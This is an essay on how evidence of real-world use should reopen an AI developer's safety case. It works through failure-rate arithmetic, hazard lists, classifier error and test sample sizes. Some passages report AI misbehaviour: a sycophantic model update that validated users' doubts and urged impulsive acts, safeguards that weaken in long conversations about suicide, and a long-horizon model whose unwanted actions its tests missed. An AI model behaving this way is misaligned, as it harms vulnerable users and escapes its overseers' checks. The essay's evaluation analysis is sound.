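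Finally, reviewers read a random sample of 50,000 short conversations with distressed users, of the same kind as those in the tests, and find seriously harmful replies in 200 of them. That is 0.4%, more than three times the limit, which directly rebuts the claim. The tests may have given 0.1% because the people or models scoring them missed harmful replies, which would undermine the evidence, or because the test users were easier to help than real ones, which would undercut the inference.

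The system may also have changed since the tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how this could happen to a model that kept learning from its users. People who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so the model might gradually learn to refuse less, and the original test results would no longer describe it.

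A single harmful reply in a short conversation, by contrast, would not be evidence against the claim, however terrible it was, because the claim allows for such replies at a rate of up to 0.12%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a million conversations with distressed users would include about 1,000 with a seriously harmful reply, and the developer accepted that number when it approved the case. Someone who finds that intolerable has a good reason to object to the 0.12% limit. The developer should still investigate each harmful reply it finds and help the person if it can.

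### The claim that the list of hazards is complete

In this safety case, the families' questions add a hazard and also undermine a premise. The developer stated that its list was complete, but the list has no entry for wrong advice about someone outside the conversation. The sideclaim is therefore false, and without it the argument no longer supports the top claim.

The same problem affects any safety case that divides safety into a list of hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby require this division to have a sideclaim that the developer has identified all the hazards and considered them individually and in combination. Controlling three hazards doesn't make a system safe if there is a fourth. Controlling each hazard separately isn't enough either if two of them are worse together, as when a distressed user asks for medical advice.

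Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the developer could support this sideclaim with evidence that analysts diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. But that evidence is about the search, and the sideclaim is about what the search found. Even a diligent search can miss something. The developer could word the sideclaim more cautiously, though this would also let it dismiss more of what it later learns:

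| Wording of the sideclaim | When a new hazard defeats it | What the developer can dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| "We have identified all hazards" | Always | Nothing, unless the list is vague |
| "We have identified all credible hazards" | When the hazard is credible | Anything it can call far-fetched |
| "We made an adequate search for hazards" | When an adequate search would have found it | Anything a careful team could have missed, however serious |

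Under the first wording, every new hazard reopens the case, which could happen every week for a general-purpose assistant. A developer might avoid this by making the list vague, with an entry such as "the assistant gives bad advice" that would already cover the families' questions. But the developer would also have to show that bad advice is rare enough on every subject, and its tests with distressed users cannot show that. The same finding would still defeat the argument, but at this supporting claim instead of at the list.

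The second wording doesn't specify who decides whether a use is "credible", or when. Before release, a team might have thought it far-fetched that families would ask a chatbot to assess a relative's risk of suicide, but nobody can call it far-fetched once such conversations are found in the logs. If "credible" means credible on the day of approval, the sideclaim still holds, even though families are in danger now. A numerical definition would be less open to dispute, but it could include extremely rare uses. For example, the developer could call a hazardous use credible if it expects at least one case a year. An assistant with ten million conversations a day has 3.65 billion a year, so even a use that occurs once in a billion conversations would count.

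The third wording fits the available evidence best. The families' questions would defeat it only if a competent team would have thought of them, perhaps after talking to people who work on crisis lines. But the sideclaim could remain true even after hundreds of deaths from hazards that nobody could reasonably have predicted. It also leaves a gap in the argument, because a proper search and control of every hazard found would show that the developer was careful, but not that the system is safe.

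To fill the gap, the developer needs a claim about what the search missed, such as the earlier example that unforeseen uses will seriously harm no more than 50 people a year. Combining this claim with the third wording seems better than using any of the three wordings alone. The developer does not have to pretend to know every hazard, but later evidence can still prove the developer wrong.

### When a small share of use breaks the limit

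The long conversations are a less clear case than they first seem because, although the tests do not cover them, they make up only 0.5% of conversations with distressed users. The developer might reasonably ask whether so few can affect a claim about all conversations with distressed users.

They can, and the calculation is short. The overall failure rate is the sum, over every kind of use, of its share of the total multiplied by its own failure rate. Suppose that 0.1% of short conversations contain a seriously harmful reply, as in the tests, and that 10% of long ones do:

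(99.5% × 0.1%) + (0.5% × 10%) = 0.0995% + 0.05% ≈ 0.15%

The limit is 0.12%, so the claim is false. Long conversations are only 0.5% of the total, but they have raised the overall failure rate by half. Short conversations account for 0.0995 of the permitted 0.12 percentage points, which leaves 0.0205 for the long ones. The claim therefore fails once more than about 4.1% of long conversations (0.0205 / 0.5%) contain a seriously harmful reply.

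| Share of long conversations | Failure rate in long conversations | Overall failure rate | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.10% | Yes |
| 0.5% | 3% | 0.11% | Yes |
| 0.5% | 10% | 0.15% | No |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.11% | Yes |
| 3% | 1% | 0.13% | No |

If long conversations grow from 0.1% to 0.5% of the total and still fail 10% of the time, the claim becomes false, even though the assistant has not changed and no new hazard has appeared. A developer that looked only for new uses would miss this increase.

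The table also shows a problem with the threshold suggested earlier, under which the 20-turn tests are adequate as long as no more than 1% of conversations run longer. Here only 0.5% do, which is within the threshold, but the claim is still false. A 1% threshold ensures that the claim holds only if long conversations fail no more than 2.1% of the time, so the developer needs a rough estimate of that failure rate to choose a sensible threshold.

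*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Xingyu Zhao, 2026) takes the same calculation from traditional software engineering. Two people can run an identical program, and one may keep triggering a fault that the other never meets. An average can therefore hide a serious danger to a few people. In the second row of the table, the claim holds, but someone in a long conversation is 30 times as likely to receive a harmful reply as someone in a short one. The developer has a hazard to deal with even though its argument still holds. For the safety case to protect people in long conversations, the developer must make a separate claim about them.

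Zhao also cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, whereas fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Similarly, the number of new uses a developer has discovered is a poor guide to whether its claim is still true, because a hundred rare uses may matter less than one that is becoming popular.

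Zhao distinguishes testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates how often a system fails. Red-teamers look for faults. If they make the assistant fail in 10% of the long conversations they try, the developer cannot use that figure in the calculation, because the red-teamers were trying to cause failures. The developer needs the failure rate in an ordinary sample of long conversations, or a statistical correction for how the red-teamers chose their attempts.

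The unit of measurement also matters. If 0.5% of conversations are long, averaging 300 turns, and the rest average ten, the long ones contain about 13% of all turns. A limit on harmful replies per turn would therefore give long conversations much more weight than a limit per conversation, so the developer should choose the unit before seeing the data.

A developer must also divide the uses sensibly. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which estimates the reliability of groups of AI agents, sorts tasks by features that predict their difficulty. It takes the share of each kind from a usage log and expresses it as a range that narrows as the log grows. A developer that sorted conversations only by topic would group long and short ones together and might never notice that their failure rates differ.

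### Evidence from one kind of use and claims about another

The developer may still hope that its 20-turn tests provide some evidence about long conversations. Reliability researchers have studied a similar problem in safety-critical software and self-driving cars, where engineers have a long record of safe operation but conditions are about to change.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%, even if nothing changes. If they already have good reason to be 95% confident that the system has no critical faults, they can expect about 10n further hours without a critical failure, according to Strigini and Povyakalo's work on conservative Bayesian inference, which makes cautious predictions from partial knowledge.

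Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini reduce the required testing further by letting confidence grow in stages. At first, an aircraft manufacturer needs assurance only for the first few aircraft over the first few months, and it can use their record to justify the next stage. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10,000 hours of testing might then be enough, instead of the billion needed without any prior confidence.

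A record of short conversations would be a weak basis for the next stage if users then began to have long ones. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) similarly warns that testing cars in one region or season may be a poor guide to how they perform in another, because thunderstorms, roadworks and heavy traffic occur with different frequencies.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticize engineers' tendency to reuse all their old evidence or discard it all. Building on work by Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao, they calculate how much the old evidence should count when there is good reason to think the new conditions are no worse. In their example, a car that has driven in a city in winter will now drive there in summer. The claim is that the car fails in at most one driving scenario in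 1,000. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessors are 90% confident that summer is no worse.

After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessors' confidence in the claim is 84.4%. If the car has also completed 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure, it rises to 89.9%. The winter scenarios raise confidence about as much as 120 more summer ones would. Further winter driving would add less and less, because the assessors would still be unsure whether summer is no worse than winter.

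The developer of the chat assistant could use this reasoning for the students, whose late-night worries are probably no harder to handle than the situations it tested. But the reasoning depends on a belief that the new conditions are no worse than the tested ones, and the developer has reason to fear that long conversations are worse, so it needs to test those directly.

A 300-turn conversation is not equivalent to 15 independent conversations of 20 turns. The assistant responds to everything earlier in the conversation, so a mistake at turn 50 can affect the next 250 turns. If the 15 stretches were independent and each had a 0.1% chance of a harmful reply, about 1.5% of the long conversations would contain one. That is well below 4.1%, so the claim would appear safe. Because of this dependence between turns, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) restrict their method in *A Hierarchical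 Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* to tasks that each begin in a fresh session. They think long contexts require a fundamentally different model.

### Where the four views would draw the line

All four views imply that the case should be reopened over a harmful-reply rate of 0.4% under tested conditions, but not over the students. They differ on whether the families and the long conversations are reasons to reopen it.

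| View | Families' questions | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Any credible doubt reopens the argument | Reopen, because the list of hazards is incomplete | Reopen at once, before anyone measures the failure rate |
| New evidence lowers confidence by degrees | Lower confidence in the list, and act if the total falls too far | Reopen if there is too great a chance that they fail more than 4.1% of the time |
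| Assumptions should be named and monitored in advance | No alarm, unless an existing indicator happens to detect the problem | Reopen if their share or failure rate crosses a limit set in advance |
| A new use is a hazard to be managed | Fix the problem, and reopen if such surprises become too common | Reduce the risk, and reopen if the total remaining risk is unacceptable |

Assurance 2.0 is the earliest to treat a premise as undermined. The long conversations cast doubt on a sideclaim, which is enough to leave the top claim unsupported. The advantage is that the developer has to investigate the problem before anyone knows how bad it is. But the top claim would also lose its support if long conversations made up only 0.001% of the total, when even a 100% failure rate among them could not break the limit. The developer could then quickly refute the doubt by doing the calculation.

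The calculation also helps someone who prefers degrees of confidence. If a developer trusts its figures for short conversations and believes there is a 30% chance that long ones fail more than 4.1% of the time, it should be 70% confident in the claim. The developer can work this out from the content of the claim, without a general formula for combining the parts of an argument. In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending their own such formulas, the product and the sum of doubts, because they had developed methods that take more account of how the parts support the whole.

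A monitoring threshold most clearly separates uses that undermine a premise from uses that only add a hazard, provided that nobody changes the threshold. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes an aircraft that uses machine learning to see where it is going as it taxis. The system is supposed to disengage if the aircraft strays too far from its path. If operators start to tolerate larger deviations than the designers specified, the paper recommends that they keep counting violations of the original requirement, because the count can reveal a growing risk before anything goes wrong. Similarly, a developer that raises its threshold for conversation length every time conversations get longer will never receive a warning.

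Treating the long conversations as a hazard allows the fastest response. On the day it discovers the problem, the developer could limit conversations with distressed users to 20 turns. Whether the limit also repairs the safety argument depends on what users do next. Some may start a new conversation and paste in the old one, and the limit may distress people who lose contact with the assistant in the middle of a crisis. The developer would have to check these effects before relying on the 20-turn tests again.

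For these two findings, a mixed approach seems best. The developer should treat an untested use as a defeater until it has at least done the calculation, because it cannot otherwise know whether the use matters. If even a pessimistic failure rate keeps the total within the limit, the developer can leave the rest of the argument unchanged.

### Reported misuse and a cyber safety case

The assistant's safety case is invented and small. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a more detailed argument on which to try the procedure. Barrett and his co-authors expanded part of it into their cyberattack example and added the seven-day limit themselves. When the template was written, developers relied largely on arguments that their models were incapable of serious harm. A developer would struggle to make this argument for a leading model now, but its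 structure is still instructive.

The claim is that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the necessary abilities. The template divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer describes risk models, each with a type of attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with a technical background but little security knowledge wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the AI model would not provide "uplift", which means raising an attacker to the level of a more skilled type.

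To show this, it tests the model on puzzles that stand in for the real work. Several side claims connect a low score to the conclusion, including that the developer chose the right risk models, that the puzzles are a good guide to real attacks, and that the testers brought out the model's full abilities. Nobody can write tests for novel attacks in advance, so the half of the argument that covers them rests on monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline.

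Reports of misuse would affect different parts of this argument:

| Reported misuse | Part of the argument it concerns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People get around the model's safeguards but gain nothing useful | None, because the argument does not rely on safeguards | Already covered |
| With the model's help, a beginner works at the level of a junior professional | The model provides no uplift | Rebuts the claim |
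| Users connect the model to tools that the testers did not try, and it becomes much more capable | The testers brought out its full abilities | Undercuts the inference from the tests |
| The model helps with real attacks although it failed the matching puzzles | The puzzles are a good guide to real attacks | Undercuts the inference from the tests |
| The model is little use to beginners but helps experts with one difficult task | The simplest risk models are enough to test | Undercuts the inference to other risks |
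| Experienced criminals carry out many more attacks, at their usual level of skill | The risk models cover every unacceptable risk | Undercuts the inference if the extra harm is unacceptable |
| Someone uses the model in a new type of attack | The developer can detect and respond to novel attacks | Triggers a revision of the safety case |
| People use the model for serious harm unrelated to cyberattacks | The wider safety case covers every major type of risk | Leaves the cyber argument intact but may defeat the wider one |

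The new way around the safeguards in the first row does not threaten this developer's safety case, which claims that the model could not help an attacker even without them. It would threaten the case of a developer that relied on those safeguards. Because the same report can defeat one safety case and be irrelevant to another, the second step of the procedure has to come before any judgement about how alarming the report is.

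The experienced criminals are the hardest case. None of them has moved to a higher level of skill, so every claim about uplift is still true. A developer that checked only those claims would record a new hazard without reopening the argument. But the argument also depends on the inference from "no uplift" to "no unacceptable risk", which fails if the model can cause unacceptable harm by making ordinary attacks more frequent. Goemans and colleagues recognise this gap and call for a definition of uplift that also covers larger or more frequent attacks.

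The division into conventional and novel attacks has a similar problem, because some attacks are neither. Goemans and colleagues define conventional attacks as using techniques that are well understood and currently observed, and novel attacks as using methods that are currently unknown. They treat the two as opposites, so they consider it logically true that the two cover all attacks, and they ask for no evidence. A technique that experts have described but nobody has yet used fits neither definition. A report of an attack using such a technique would defeat a sideclaim that looked impossible to defeat. The developer could prevent this by defining a novel attack as any attack that is not conventional.

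Goemans and colleagues also recommend setting conservative limits on test scores, so that a modest improvement in practice does not make the model dangerous. If the developer approves the model only when its scores are far below a junior professional's, it may not need to reopen its case when users find a slightly better set of tools. The chat assistant had a much smaller margin, with a measured failure rate of 0.1% and a limit of 0.12%.

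A developer's options for responding to a new type of attack depend on how it released the model. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model while it investigates. If anyone can download the model, copies will remain in use whatever the developer decides. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that a safety case for an open model may need more foresight and a more comprehensive analysis of risks before release. A new type of attack on an open model may defeat the argument that the developer can respond in time, even if the developer detects the attack on the first day.

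## How much evidence makes an observed use a defeater

The four-step procedure determines how a pattern of use would affect the argument, assuming the pattern is real. In practice, a developer first has to establish that the pattern exists, and its information about users is often incomplete or wrong. How much evidence the developer needs depends on whether it wants to record a doubt, sustain that doubt or refute it.

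### Recording, sustaining and refuting a doubt

Recording a doubt should take very little evidence. One complaint or one odd conversation is enough if somebody can explain which part of the safety case it concerns and why. Bloomfield and colleagues accept even vaguer doubts, but Gohar and colleagues note that nobody can properly evaluate a challenge without a rationale or disprove one without a defined scope. An entry such as "a user reports that the assistant encouraged self-harm around turn 200, and no test went past turn 20" supplies both. The developer loses a few hours if the report turns out to be false, but if nobody records it, the problem may not come up again until someone else is hurt.

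Sustaining a doubt takes evidence that the pattern is real and that it breaks the argument. Such evidence is sometimes easy to get. For example, the chat assistant's safety case includes a sideclaim that the test conversations are representative of real ones. But 0.5% of real conversations with distressed users run past 20 turns, and none of the test conversations did. Software can count turns almost without error, so the developer can show that the sideclaim is wrong without reading any conversations.

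The claim that no more than 0.12% of conversations with distressed users contain a seriously harmful reply is harder to overturn. By the earlier calculation, it fails if more than 4.1% of the long conversations contain one. To show this, somebody has to read a sample of those conversations and find more harmful replies than chance would explain.

To refute a doubt, the developer needs evidence that would probably have looked different if the doubt were justified. A month without complaints refutes nothing if distressed people rarely complain. A doubt can therefore remain unresolved for a long time. Since the burden of proof lies with the developer, it can't treat an unresolved doubt as a refuted one.

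### How developers observe use

Anthropic introduced a tool called Clio in 2024 to find patterns in conversations while keeping each one private. A language model summarises the topic of every conversation in one sentence, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters, and another model names and briefly describes each cluster for analysts to study. Unlike an indicator that the developer sets before release, this method can reveal a use that nobody thought to look for.

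Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) applied Clio to about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. Even a sample of that size can miss a rare use. One that occurs in a millionth of conversations would appear four or five times, and Clio would probably merge them into a larger cluster. The sample also came only from free and Pro accounts, so it excluded businesses that build Claude into their own products. The developer of a model that anyone can download sees even less, because it has no logs from copies that people run on their own computers.

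Anthropic did not follow individual users over time, so it could not study whether anyone had become emotionally dependent on Claude. Its *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports an average of no more than 1.15 conversations per user in each category of the sample. As Anthropic points out, this shows that a few heavy users did not drive the results, but it does not rule out such users. The study also left out extreme patterns of use and conversations in which an AI reinforces delusions. These uses may matter most to a safety case.

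A classifier detects uses that somebody has already defined, so it is better suited to estimating how common those uses are. In user studies, researchers can follow the same people for weeks and ask how they feel, but the studies are small. If 0.15% of users have a certain problem, a study of 1,000 people would include one or two of them on average.

Incident reports, including those from lawsuits, can describe a single case in far more detail. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* describes how a court combined several mental health-related cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. A few incident reports are enough to record a doubt, and one well-documented case can sustain a defeater if the developer had claimed that such a case would never happen.

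### When false alarms outnumber real cases

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about one in 10,000 messages to ChatGPT showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Behaviour this rare is difficult to measure even with a good classifier.

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of such messages and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. In a million messages, 100 show the signs, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900. The share of flagged messages that are real cases is therefore:

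90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of flagged messages are false alarms. A developer that counted the flags would estimate that 1% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania, about a hundred times the true figure. OpenAI makes a similar comparison with medical tests for rare diseases and says it tolerates some false alarms to catch more real cases.

The developer can correct its estimate by having people read some of the flagged messages. If they read 1,000 and find nine real cases, the flagged messages probably contain about 90 in total. But this check would not find the ten cases the classifier missed, which are among almost 990,000 unflagged messages. A random sample of 1,000 of those would have about a 1% chance of including any of the ten.

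Adding a second classifier with the same error rates would help if it made different mistakes. It would also flag 81 of the 90 real cases but only about 100 of the false alarms, so about 45% of the messages flagged by both would be real. Two classifiers built on the same model would probably share many mistakes, so combining them would help less.

Errors also matter for more common uses. To check its results, Anthropic had people label 100 conversations from users who had chosen to share them. The labelers agreed with Claude about the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. Some of the disagreements could be about which kind of emotional conversation it was, so the other 15.7% is not a false-alarm rate. But if Claude had found every emotional conversation and also wrongly counted 2% of the rest, the true share would be about 0.9%, not the 2.9% that Anthropic reported.

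A change in the classifier can also look like a change in behaviour. OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones because its tools change. Before a developer treats a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% as evidence that a use is spreading, it should run the new classifier on the old conversations.

### Chatbots as counsellors and companions

The use of general-purpose chatbots for personal advice, emotional support or company shows how usage evidence accumulates. Anthropic classified 2.9% of its sample as "affective", meaning that people sought this kind of help. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. According to Anthropic, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had found similarly low rates for ChatGPT, and OpenAI had found that emotional topics were more common in voice conversations.

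Anthropic did not design Claude for emotional support, and people did not always set out to use it that way. In longer conversations, coaching or counselling occasionally turned into companionship. A developer that classified conversations by their opening messages would miss this shift.

University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that Anthropic later analyzed one million conversations and found that about 6% involved requests for personal advice, such as whether to take a job or leave a partner. This does not show that this kind of use had doubled, because the two analyses used different categories, and someone who asks whether to accept a job offer may not be looking for emotional support.

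OpenAI learned the importance of such uses partly through a mistake. In April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

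Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. That was enough to record a doubt. OpenAI went ahead because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and users sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them. The results could have looked just as good if the testers were right, so they did not refute the doubt. OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on such impressions even when the measurements look good.

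OpenAI also acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier. This use "wasn't a primary focus" at the time. The tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI checked how its models answered questions about topics such as suicide and health.

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) in August 2025, after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. It reported that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later. OpenAI's classifiers also sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block an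 unsafe reply.

In October, OpenAI published estimates of how many people might be affected. The last column is based on 800 million weekly users, the figure the newsletter Platformer used when it reported the estimates.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
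| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added. In the second row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI called all of these figures its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially.

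### The premises that failed

None of these accounts mentions a safety case for ChatGPT, so it is only possible to ask which premises would have failed if OpenAI had written one:

| What OpenAI reported | Premise that would fail | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice had grown, and no pre-release test tracked sycophancy | The tests cover the important ways people use the model | Started adding sycophancy tests to its release process |
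| Safeguards can weaken in long conversations | Results from short conversations also apply to long ones | Worked on the safeguards and created tests with long conversations |
| Some users show signs of psychosis, mania or emotional reliance | The standard tests cover every serious mental health hazard | Added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to the standard tests |

The August statement is the closest match to the hypothetical assistant with its 20-turn tests. It would sustain a defeater against any argument that relied on short tests alone, because the developer had observed that its safeguards sometimes failed in long conversations. It would not show how often they failed, so it could not establish whether the overall failure rate was above a particular limit.

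OpenAI revised its models, its tests and the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It also published an addendum to GPT-5's system card, which describes the model's safety testing. There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic revised a published safety case in response to this kind of use. In September 2026, OpenAI was still working towards full safety cases.

In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", which are short, temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it did not give the starting rate. An improvement from 40% to 60% would fit this description and leave a failure rate of 40%, but so would an improvement from 64% to 96%, which would leave a failure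 rate of 4%.

A further report may add little on this subject. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI announced in October that it would publish its first Community Safety Report, on preventing violence, in early 2027. OpenAI also said that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. That number could rise because more users threatened violence or because OpenAI became better at noticing such threats.

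### Small shares of a very large number

OpenAI describes conversations about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare". Platformer accepts that the percentages look low but calls the absolute numbers "disturbingly large". It also points to a wider mental health crisis, citing a National Alliance on Mental Illness estimate that almost one in four Americans has a mental illness in any given year. Many of ChatGPT's users would therefore be in distress even if they had never used it.

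These observations are compatible, and how much they matter depends on the claim in a safety case. If the claim is an upper limit on the proportion of distressed users' conversations that contain a harmful reply, it doesn't matter that these users are a small share of all users. Gaining 100 million users who only want help with spreadsheets would not change that proportion.

A claim about the total number of people harmed depends heavily on the size of the user base. If 1% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week received a seriously harmful reply, that would be 12,000 people. To keep the weekly number below 100, the developer would need a rate below one in 12,000.

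The general rate of mental illness matters if the developer claims that its assistant leaves people no worse off than they would be without it. To test that claim, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use the assistant, because the number of distressed users alone cannot show whether the assistant is helping or harming them.

OpenAI's first report on teenage use, published in October 2026, put average use at less than 15 minutes a day. But according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Reuters reporting, OpenAI also said that fewer than 2% of teenage users had used ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. Two percent of ten million teenagers would be 200,000. A developer worried about long conversations should study the teenagers who have them separately.

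Relative improvements are equally hard to compare with a limit. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 model fell short of the desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often across several areas of mental health. A 65% reduction would lower a 10% failure rate to 3.5%, below the hypothetical assistant's limit of 4.1%, but would lower a 20% rate only to 7%.

### How many conversations would refute the doubt

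Suppose the developer of the hypothetical assistant now wants to show that fewer than 4.1% of its long conversations contain a seriously harmful reply. It collects a number of long conversations, n, and has people read them. If the true rate were 4.1%, the probability of finding no harmful reply in any of them would be:

(1 − 0.041)ⁿ

This falls below 5% when n reaches 72. A common shortcut, dividing three by the failure rate, gives 73. If 73 independent and representative conversations contain no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 4.1%, meaning that an assistant with a failure rate of 4.1% or higher would pass this test no more than 5% of the time.

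The same sample could sustain the doubt or leave it unresolved:

| Conversations with a harmful reply, out of 73 | Conclusion at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| None | The rate is below 4.1%, and the doubt is refuted |
| 1 to 6 | The evidence does not settle the question |
| 7 or more | The rate is above 4.1%, and the doubt is sustained |

The middle row covers many likely results. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1%, well within the limit, would still have about a 52% chance of at least one failure in 73 conversations. A developer that expects this could plan a larger test from the start, allowing one failure in 114 conversations or two in 152, and still have 95% confidence.

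The developer must choose the test's size in advance, though. Suppose it runs 73 conversations, finds one failure, and only then decides to continue to 114. An assistant right at the limit would now have about a 7% chance of passing, because it gets a second attempt. Extending the test after every failure would raise that chance further.

These numbers are manageable because 4.1% is a fairly generous limit. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in 12,000 people receive a harmful reply, the developer would need about 36,000 trials without a failure.

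Far fewer trials can be enough to sustain a doubt. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported on tests of OpenAI's new mode for teenagers, which can alert parents to dangerous conversations. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert arrived. If the system sent an alert half the time, the chance of getting no alerts from 12 independent accounts would be one in 4,096.

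OpenAI replied that the tests did not accurately reflect how the system works. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI said that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests had probably finished by then. Common Sense Media, which published the tests, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had received a timely alert. They disagree about whether the tests were representative, which more tests of the same kind would not settle.

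### Why the trials are rarely independent

The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent, and a developer is unlikely to have 73 independent conversations. It might write ten scripts about ten imaginary users and run each one seven or eight times. If all runs of a script tend to succeed or fail together, the developer effectively has ten trials. Ten successes would rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

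Using another model to play the users causes a similar problem, because all 73 imaginary people may share that model's habits, such as stating their problem clearly or responding well to advice. Real conversations are also related if several come from one person. The developer could take only one long conversation from each user, but would then miss risks that build up across several conversations. OpenAI gives this as a reason for its safety summaries, because a request may look harmless until someone sees what the same person wrote earlier in another conversation.

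The people who judge the conversations can introduce shared errors as well. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate responses in sensitive conversations, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If reviewers of the hypothetical assistant miss 30% of the conversations that contain a seriously harmful reply, the developer needs about 103 conversations without a reported failure instead of 73. Whoever reviews the safety case should agree on what counts as a harmful reply before anyone reads the sample.

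### Why they are hard to make representative

A representative trial would be a random sample of the long conversations that distressed people actually have. Collecting one raises privacy problems and exposes users to the risk the developer is investigating. Most developers therefore rely partly on artificial tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) find in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most such tests cover too little, do not resemble real use, and are generally recognisable to the model as tests.

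An alternative developed at OpenAI starts with real conversations between people and an earlier model, with identifying details removed. The researchers replace one of the old model's replies in each conversation with a reply from the new model, given only what came before, and check the new replies for problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that in tests with GPT-5 models, this method correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common 92% of the time.

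This makes the conversations more realistic, but it doesn't fully reproduce a long one. If the new model replies only at turn 300, the old model has written every earlier reply. A new model that encourages a user's despair from the first turn might have made the conversation much worse by then. To test for that, the developer needs the new model to reply from the beginning, with a real or simulated person responding to it.

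The method also cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania and the model responds harmfully to 4% of these, the harmful replies make up one in 250,000 messages. A simulation based on ordinary traffic would miss them, so the developer would have to select sensitive conversations deliberately.

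Deliberately selecting difficult conversations makes failures easier to find, but it also makes it harder to estimate how often they occur in ordinary use. OpenAI created a set of long conversations in which its models were especially likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable. In the hypothetical safety case, this result would neither confirm the doubt nor remove it. A failure rate just under 5% would exceed the 4.1% limit, but the rate in ordinary long conversations is probably lower because OpenAI chose difficult ones. Without knowing how much lower, the developer could not use the result in its calculation.

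Tests based on known failures have the same limitation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work on its own for long periods and that, during internal use, behaved in unwanted ways its tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. This was good evidence that the safeguards worked against problems like those already seen, but it could not show how often the model would misbehave in new ways.

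The developer of the chat assistant could combine these methods by using difficult conversations to find out how the assistant fails, then estimating how often it fails from a random sample of real long conversations whose users have agreed to share them. But people in a crisis may be less willing to share what they wrote. If they are also more likely to receive harmful replies, 73 conversations without a failure would make the assistant look safer than it is.

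## How nuclear and medical regulators reopen a safety analysis

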